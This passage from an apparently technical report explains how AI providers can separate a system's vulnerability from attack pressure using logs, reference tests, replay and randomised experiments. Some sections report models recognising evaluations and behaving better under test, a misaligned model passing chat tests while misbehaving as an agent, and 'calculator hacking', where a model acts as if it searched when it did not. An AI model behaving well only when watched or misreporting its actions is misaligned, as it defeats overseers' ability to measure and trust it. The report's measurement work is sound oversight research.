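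In the latest data, from February to September 2025, the database had 13.2 deepfake incidents a month, its highest level, yet the signal adjusted for exposure was close to average. Abraham and colleagues leave open whether the risk had returned to normal or the number of stars had grown faster than the number of incidents.

Pan and colleagues take a stricter view, using incident narratives to classify the causes of failure but not to estimate rates, because the narratives lack exposure data. The vehicle comparison supports this position, and the deepfake series does not refute it. A database can still show that a type of failure has happened, describe how it happened and set a lower limit on its frequency, so it is worth consulting one before deciding what to log.

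### Incidents divided by use

Insurers need failure rates to set prices, so they have tried to work with rough measures of use. An appendix to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) combines incidents from the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, and disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic into one index. It divides this by an index of use that includes active users, messages, tokens and business spending on AI models. Between 2023 and 2025, incidents grew to 3.8 times their 2023 level and use to 19.3 times, so the ratio fell by about 80 per cent. The ratio also fell in 44 of 45 versions that left out one or two data series.

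The size of the fall depends heavily on which series are compared. Incidents in the AI Incident Database roughly doubled while business spending grew 25-fold, so the ratio of incidents to spending fell by 91 per cent. The only comparison within a single company compares OpenAI's content-moderation actions and reports with messages to ChatGPT. From 2024 to 2025, the actions and reports grew 5.1-fold and messages grew 5.8-fold, so the ratio fell by 12.5 per cent.

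Neither figure is a good estimate of how reliability changed. Trout and colleagues suspect that the public database misses a growing share of incidents as AI failures become less newsworthy, which would exaggerate the improvement. They describe their conclusion as directional, which is about as much as three annual data points can support. Moderation figures rise when a company searches harder for misuse, and they include harm that the company prevented. An increase in banned accounts may mean more attackers, better detection or more users, none of which is a change in the model's own vulnerability.

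A provider's internal records could support much more. Pan and colleagues want a log that links each task to the system's configuration and exposure, the tools and memory it used, the permission checks, any human intervention and the outcome. With such a log, an operator could calculate failures per tool call for each version and check whether a repair worked. Pan and colleagues know of no public field record of this kind for AI agents.

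### What reporting rules require

Mandatory reporting could reduce dependence on news coverage, but most current rules require companies to describe individual failures and don't require them to report how much people used the system. The table summarises these rules.

| Rule | Who reports | What they report | Is exposure required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's self-driving test rules | Companies testing on public roads | Collisions, disengagements and mileage | Yes, in miles |
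| US crash-reporting order | Makers and operators of automated and driver-assistance systems | Crashes that meet set criteria | No fleet mileage |
| EU AI Act, Articles 73 and 55 | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems, and providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents | No |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control | No |
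| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers of frontier models | Much the same as SB 53 | No |

Mengesha and colleagues note that the EU's reports go to different authorities and that nobody is required to combine or publish them. The two state laws also don't require companies to publish their incident reports. Researchers may therefore see few of these reports and be unable to calculate a rate from them.

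The laws should at least reduce reporting delays. California requires an incident report within 15 days and New York within 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act* by The Paypers (2026). But without data on exposure, growing use could still explain a rise in reports. These incidents are also so rare that even with exposure data, a few years of reports would give a very uncertain rate.

The data collected under the US crash-reporting order include many failures but do not include exposure. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which issued the order, warns users that it has not adjusted the crash counts for the number of vehicles or the miles they drove.

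Article 72 of the EU AI Act comes closer to covering exposure. It requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on performance after release, but Mengesha and colleagues point out that it doesn't specify how to analyse the data. Regulators could address part of this gap by requiring each incident report to include the system's version and the number of requests or hours of use since the previous report. Abraham and colleagues also recommend that reports include details of the system and its deployment.

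### Model assumptions and three kinds of log

The table compares the main assumptions of frailty and latent-state models with what each kind of log contains. The last column describes data that a provider could record but that outsiders can rarely access.

| Assumption | California's car records | Public incident databases | Providers' own telemetry |
|---|---|---|---|
| The log contains all failures, or a steady share | Reporting is mandatory, but disengagements depend on the driver | Fails, because coverage varies with media attention | Reasonable for errors and timeouts, doubtful for wrong answers that nobody notices |
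| Exposure is known | Yes, in miles per car and month | No, only rough substitutes | Yes, in requests, tokens or tool calls |
| Each unit stays the same | Doubtful, because the reports identify the car but not the software version | Cannot be checked, because entries often name only a product or company | Holds between updates if the log records every change |
| Units fail repeatedly | Yes, but the average car had fewer than two disengagements | Rarely possible to follow one unit | Yes, for most large deployments |
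| Units face the same pressure | Plausible within a fleet, doubtful between companies | Unknown | Plausible if the provider assigns traffic at random |
| Pressure is measured separately from failures | No, because speed and type of road are missing | No, because failed attacks are missing | Yes for server load, only partly for attacks |
| Failures are independent, given frailty and pressure | Plausible for separate cars, less so for one car on the same route | Doubtful, because one prominent case can lead reporters to others | Testable with exact times and links between accounts |
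| The rules generating failures are stationary | Doubtful over two years of updates and new routes | Fails, because use, attention and editorial practice all change | Plausible only for short periods |

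## Tests that hold the pressure fixed

A provider can test its system under a level of attack or load that it chooses, then compare the result with the failures in live use. This lets it learn how vulnerable the system is without waiting for a calm month.

### A reference test at regular intervals

The cheapest design is a fixed set of test requests, which the provider sends to the live system every week or month. For a single deployment, the equation with frailty and pressure becomes

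live failure rate = λ₀ × Z × s

test failure rate = λ₀ × Z × r

where s is the current pressure of live use and r is the strength of the test, which stays the same. Dividing this month's rates by last month's removes λ₀ and r:

change in vulnerability = test rate now / test rate before

change in pressure = change in live rate / change in test rate

The provider therefore doesn't need to know how much harder or easier the test is than ordinary use. For example, live failures might rise from 10 to 40 per 1,000 requests, with the reference test at 4 per 1,000 before the rise.

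| Test failures per 1,000 after the rise | Change in vulnerability | Change in pressure |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | None | Quadrupled |
| 8 | Doubled | Doubled |
| 16 | Quadrupled | None |

The calculation assumes that a change in vulnerability multiplies the test rate and the live rate by the same factor. If an update makes the assistant easier to manipulate through web pages and the test involves no browsing, the test rate stays at 4 and the provider wrongly attributes the resulting live failures to attackers instead of the update. It helps to divide the test by kind of request, in the same proportions as live use, and compare the results for each kind. The test also shares its servers with live traffic, so the provider should run it at similar load each time or count timeouts separately.

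The test needs many requests. With 10,000 requests each month, a rise from 4 to 8 failures per 1,000 requests means 40 failures and then 80. If the counts are Poisson, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio runs from 1.4 to 2.9. With 1,000 requests each month, it runs from 0.6 to 6.6, so the provider can't tell whether vulnerability rose or fell.

In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) checked that a reference test showed no difference between two samples of answers from the same unchanged model. Kaplan then trained two small open models further on medical advice, a chosen share of which was subtly harmful, to see how small a change the test could detect. It reliably detected shifts of a few percentage points. Two of the test's three parts each had 30 questions in six wordings. Kaplan counted 30 independent items in each of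 these parts rather than 180, because answers to different wordings of a question are correlated. Most of the noise came from the models rather than the AI judge that scored them, so adding questions would improve precision more than using a better judge. A judge's errors largely cancel in a before-and-after comparison if the judge stays the same.

Kaplan's results also show how the central assumption can fail. One of the models, Qwen3.5-9B, can answer with reasoning on or off. With reasoning on, its answers looked no worse than those of a model trained only on correct advice until 90 per cent of the training advice was harmful, but with reasoning off, they got steadily worse as the harmful share grew. If a provider tests with reasoning on while many customers turn it off to save money, the test failure rate can stay flat as live failures rise, and the provider will wrongly calculate that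 pressure has increased.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave better when it can tell that it is being tested. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues showed OpenAI's GPT-5.2 complete records of its own runs and asked it which were tests. It classified 98.9 to 100 per cent of the runs from standard evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4 per cent of real conversations. It seemed to recognise most of the tests by obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions.

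Models mention being tested much less often while they work. GPT-5.2 referred to being evaluated in its written reasoning in 27 per cent of runs in one group of alignment tests. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites about 9 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7 in one alignment evaluation, and *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found such remarks extremely rare in its own tests. These figures are lower limits on how often models recognise a test, because a model can recognise one without mentioning it.

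It is less clear how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work in which adding or removing remarks about being tested had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models. It also cites an earlier study in which doing so changed how often models took covert actions. Kaplan found no less drift on the most test-like questions than on the others.

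In a reference test, a system's recognition of test requests matters mainly if it changes between versions. If every version recognises the same share of requests and behaves perfectly on them, the measured failure rate is too low each month, but the ratio between versions is correct. If the old version recognises 20 per cent of the requests and the new one 60 per cent, the share that works as a real test falls from 80 to 40 per cent, which exactly hides a doubling of vulnerability.

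Training can also adapt a model to a fixed set of test requests without the model recognizing them. Kaplan describes an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which further safety training on chat-style prompts made a misaligned model look fine in chat tests, while it went on misbehaving in tasks where it acted as an agent. Similarly, if a provider patches each failed test request, its test failure rate will fall faster than its real vulnerability, and attackers who obtain the list can avoid everything on it. Keeping the set secret and replacing part of it each month reduces both problems. To keep the results comparable, the provider can run the old and new requests on one unchanged version of the system. If that version fails on 4 per 1,000 of the old requests and 6 per 1,000 of the new ones, the new requests are 1.5 times as hard.

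### Replaying logged requests

A test is harder to recognise when it uses real requests. Williams and colleagues took conversations from an earlier version of ChatGPT, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next reply. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1 per cent of these replays as tests, about the same as for live traffic.

Replay can separate vulnerability from pressure if the provider runs both versions on both months' requests. The numbers here are illustrative, in failures per 1,000 requests.

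| | Last month's requests | This month's requests |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 10 | 20 |
| New version | 20 | 40 |

The columns show that the new version is twice as vulnerable to the same requests, and the rows show that this month's requests are twice as dangerous to the same version. If the new version had 80 failures on this month's requests instead of 40, the two effects would no longer simply multiply, perhaps because attackers had found methods that work especially well on the new version.

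Williams and colleagues used replay to forecast how often GPT-5.4 would show 20 kinds of misbehaviour after release. When a rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, replay predicted the direction correctly 84 per cent of the time. But overall its forecasts were no better than assuming each rate would match the previous model's, partly because many rates hardly changed. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the live rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

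To find out why, they also replayed GPT-5.4's live conversations on GPT-5.4 itself. A perfect replay would give the live rate, so any difference must come from the replay environment. The replay environment accounted for most of the largest errors. The change in requests between the two models would have caused at most about a 2.5-fold error. A provider should run this same-model replay before it attributes a difference between replayed and live rates to pressure.

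Even an accurate replay omits how users react to the new model. The new model also replies to conversations that contain the old version's replies, so it may repeat the old version's mistakes. Logged attacks add a further bias because attackers kept the prompts that worked on the old version, which makes the new version look safer than it will be once they adapt. Replaying an agent's work also requires simulating its tools. When a second model tried to tell real runs from replays with simulated tools, it at first picked the replay as real in 11.6 per cent of cases. This rose to 49.5 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected by chance, when the simulator had access to the original run, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only network services.

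Outside researchers can use public conversations. When Williams and colleagues replayed WildChat, a collection from 2023 and 2024, their forecasts were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data.

### Random assignment of versions and load

Two versions that serve randomly assigned traffic at the same time face the same pressure on average, which the earlier comparison of versions A and B had to assume. A provider could also keep one old version unchanged and send it a constant share of accounts, say 5 per cent. The old version's vulnerability stays fixed, so changes in its failure rate measure changes in pressure. If its rate goes from 10 to 20 failures per 1,000 while the main service's goes from 10 to 40, pressure has doubled and so has the main service's vulnerability. There is no separate test for the model to recognise, but some customers get an older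 version that may have known security holes.

Assigning single requests to versions gives the most data, but a conversation may then switch versions partway through, and a retry may reach a different version from the first attempt. Assigning whole accounts avoids both problems but leaves fewer independent units, and attackers with several accounts may discover which ones run the weaker version.

The attackers' reaction lets us estimate g, the exponent for how strongly they favour weak units, which we can't get from an ordinary log. At the start of the experiment, attackers don't yet know which accounts are weak, so the ratio of failures per account between versions is the true one. Once they favour the weak accounts, a true ratio of 2 becomes 2^(1 + g). If the ratio begins at 2 and settles at 4, g is about 1. This works only if neither version changes in the meantime.

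The provider can also randomise load. Each hour, a coin toss could decide whether a group of servers runs with all its machines or with 80 per cent of them, which gives each machine 25 per cent more work. High-load and low-load hours would then have the same mix of requests on average. The provider should compare hours by coin toss rather than by measured load, because failed requests are retried and so raise measured load. It should also leave a gap between hours so that one hour's queue does not spill into the next. Running two versions of the system under both loads would show whether load adds a fixed amount to the failure rate or multiplies it. Few providers will deliberately overload servers that handle paying customers' requests, so tests of extreme load require copied requests on separate servers.

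### A fixed budget of expert attacks

Experts can look for new weaknesses that a fixed list of requests doesn't cover. The provider has people of similar skill attack each version for the same number of hours, with the same tools and access, and counts distinct breaches. Random assignment of experts to versions matters because a team that attacks the old version first will use what it learned on the new one and make it look weaker.

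Such tests are expensive and imprecise. If 100 hours produce 6 breaches of one version and another 100 hours produce 12 of the other, the ratio is 2, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.75 to 5.3. An hour of expert effort also puts more pressure on a system as methods and software improve over the years. Testing the same old version in every round corrects for this, at least for skills that work equally well on the old and new versions.

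### Raising the stress on purpose

All these tests are slow if failures are rare. Engineers who test durable products speed things up with accelerated testing, in which they raise the stress, observe failures sooner and extrapolate back to normal use. *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* (2025), which presents a public collection of AI reliability data, gives the basic relation:

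F₀(t) = Fₛ(t/A)

Here F₀(t) is the probability of failure by time t in normal use, Fₛ is the same probability under stress, and A is the acceleration factor. If A is 50, a system is as likely to fail within 100 hours of normal use as within 2 hours under stress.

Hong and colleagues describe several ways to accelerate tests of AI systems. Use-rate acceleration runs the system more often, for example by driving a test car 200 miles a day instead of 20. Input-data acceleration uses harder inputs, such as noisy data, adversarial attacks, or photographs of identical twins for a face recognition system. Environment acceleration puts the system in conditions outside its training data. For agents, Pan and colleagues suggest testing with corrupted memory, content designed to trap the agent, and tools that crash or return wrong values.

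Extrapolation is easiest with use-rate acceleration. If other conditions stay the same, A is the ratio of the two rates of use, which is 10 for the car. For the other kinds of acceleration, someone has to estimate A, and Hong and colleagues call this the key step. Engineers who heat a component can often use a formula from chemistry that relates reaction speed to temperature, but no comparable formula exists for attacks on a language model.

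The choice of curve can therefore determine the estimated failure rate at the normal level of attack. If a service has 20 failures per 1,000 requests at 10 times the normal level and 40 at 20 times, a curve that makes failures proportional to attack gives 2 per 1,000 at the normal level. A curve that doubles failures each time attack rises by another 10 times the normal level gives about 10.7. A third test at 40 times the normal level would distinguish the curves, because the first predicts 80 failures per 1,000 and the second predicts 160. But it would not prove that the better curve holds down to the normal level.

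Artificial conditions can also differ from real ones in ways that no curve can correct. Hong and colleagues cite a study that repeated simulated driving tests on a real track. Of the tests that were safe in simulation, 93.3 per cent were also safe on the track, but only 62.5 per cent of those that were unsafe in simulation were also unsafe on the track.

In *Quantitative assessment of machine learning reliability and resilience*, Faddi, da Mata and colleagues (2024) trained an image classifier on 50,000 small pictures until it reached a set accuracy, such as 70 per cent. They used the other 10,000 to create adversarial images by two methods, with random amounts of distortion, and mixed them with clean images. They counted the classifier's errors, retrained it on the mixture and repeated the cycle, for example 30 times. Accuracy fell at first and then recovered.

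Faddi and colleagues modelled the errors with a baseline hazard h(t) for each round and a factor g = exp(β·x(t)) for measured conditions such as the amount of distortion and the mix of attack methods. The probability that a potential error escapes discovery in a round is (1 − h(t))^g. With h = 0.1, it is 0.90 when g is 1 and 0.81 when g is 2. Models with these conditions tracked the errors more accurately than models without them, which supports recording the conditions along with the failures. But the classifier changed with every retraining while the attacks also varied, so the data don't cleanly separate its vulnerability from the pressure of the attacks. Testing an unretrained copy on the same images in each round would have separated them. Faddi and colleagues also fitted the models to 90 per cent of the data and predicted the rest, which tests prediction under attack but not extrapolation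 to ordinary images.

### An experiment with 84,540 agent runs

When there are several stresses, a factorial experiment tests every combination of them. In *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026) ran one based on the marshmallow test, in which children can eat one marshmallow now or wait for two. At each of 20 steps, an agent could take a small reward and end the run, which counted as a failure, or wait for a larger one. They tested eight models and varied four things: whether agents saw what others did, the age of the character they played, how much that character craved the reward, and whether they had to question themselves before acting. This gave 2 × 4 × 4 × 2 = 64 combinations per model.

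About one run in six ended early. Bogdanov and colleagues modelled the hazard h at step t as

log(h / (1 − h)) = α(t) + β·x

where α(t) can differ freely from step to step and x contains the assigned conditions and the model. Playing a child multiplied the odds of failure at each step by 8.65 compared with playing an adult, and playing an older person multiplied them by 5.6. A strong craving raised the odds about fourfold compared with no stated attitude to the reward. Compulsory self-questioning raised them by 10 per cent, and seeing other agents made no significant difference.

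The experimenters set the conditions, so hidden differences in use can't explain these effects. The meaning of the effects is less certain, because an agent told to play a child may take the marshmallow simply by following its instructions well. Bogdanov and colleagues also caution that the roles may change the agent's objective.

They also found three shapes of hazard: low and nearly flat for GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, highest at the start for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and peaking both early and late for Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small. But the survival curves pool the different characters, so early failures among agents that play children could create an early peak through selection alone. Separate curves for each of the 64 combinations would show how much of an early peak remains. The regression also gives all eight models the same α(t), which conflicts with the finding that their hazards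 have different shapes.

### Checking the fitted model

After fitting a model to its log and tests, the provider should check the model in several ways. These checks cannot replace the tests, because two explanations that predict the same failures will pass every check equally well.

The rescaled-time test adds up the fitted intensity over each gap between failures. Half a day at 2 failures a day gives a total of 1, and so does a tenth of a day at 10. If the model is right, these totals are independent and follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, so about 37 per cent exceed 1 and 5 per cent exceed 3. Too many very small totals suggest clustering that the model has missed, such as contagion. In a latent-state model, the intensity at each moment must use only earlier data, because smoothed estimates, which also use later data, make the fit look better than it is.

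**Dispersion.** In a frailty model, the denominator of φ, the measure from the self-driving car data, should be the expected variance m + vm², not m. If φ is still well above 1, something other than the modelled frailty is adding variation to the counts. Pan and colleagues note that widening the standard errors allows for such variation but doesn't explain it.

The analyst can test the method by simulating logs from a system with known frailty and pressure, each the same size as the real log, and fitting the model to each. The estimates should centre on the true values, and about 95 per cent of the 95 per cent intervals should contain them. These simulations often show that the real log is too small for precise estimates. With 30 deployments, one expected failure each and a true frailty variance v of 0.5, the simple estimate of v has a standard deviation of roughly 0.5, as large as v itself.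 With ten expected failures each, the standard deviation is about 0.2. Simulating contagion without any pressure is also useful, because it shows whether the model detects pressure that isn't there. A provider can run a similar check on the real system by deliberately weakening a small test deployment and seeing whether the analysis attributes the extra failures to vulnerability.

Refitting the model with a different frailty distribution, such as the lognormal, or without the largest units shows whether the estimate of v and the split between vulnerability and pressure depend on these choices. If the split changes, the provider should report the whole range.

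### What the log has to contain

Separating vulnerability from pressure requires at least the fields below.

| Field | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Exact time of each request, each failure and its discovery | Clustering, rescaled time and reporting delay |
| Version, deployment and account, with every change of prompt, tool or filter | Frailty, and the date when a new unit begins |
| Requests, tokens and tool calls, including successful ones | Exposure |
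| Kind of request, reasoning setting and sampling settings | Comparison of like with like in tests and live use |
| Type and severity of failure, and who or what detected it | Changes in detection |
| Load just before the request, and a link from each retry to the first attempt | Load that the failure did not cause |
| Suspected attacks, including unsuccessful ones, and their method | Attack pressure |
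| Live or test traffic, and the probability of the assigned version or load | Reference tests and random assignment |
| Version of the test set and of the judge | Comparable test results over time |
| Earlier failures that the agent or user could see | Contagion |
| Underlying cause and date of repair | Repeated failures from one weakness |

A large service can't store all of this for every request, but it can keep every known failure and a random 1 per cent of the other requests, then count each sampled request 100 times when calculating exposure. People should also check some of the sampled requests for unnoticed wrong answers.
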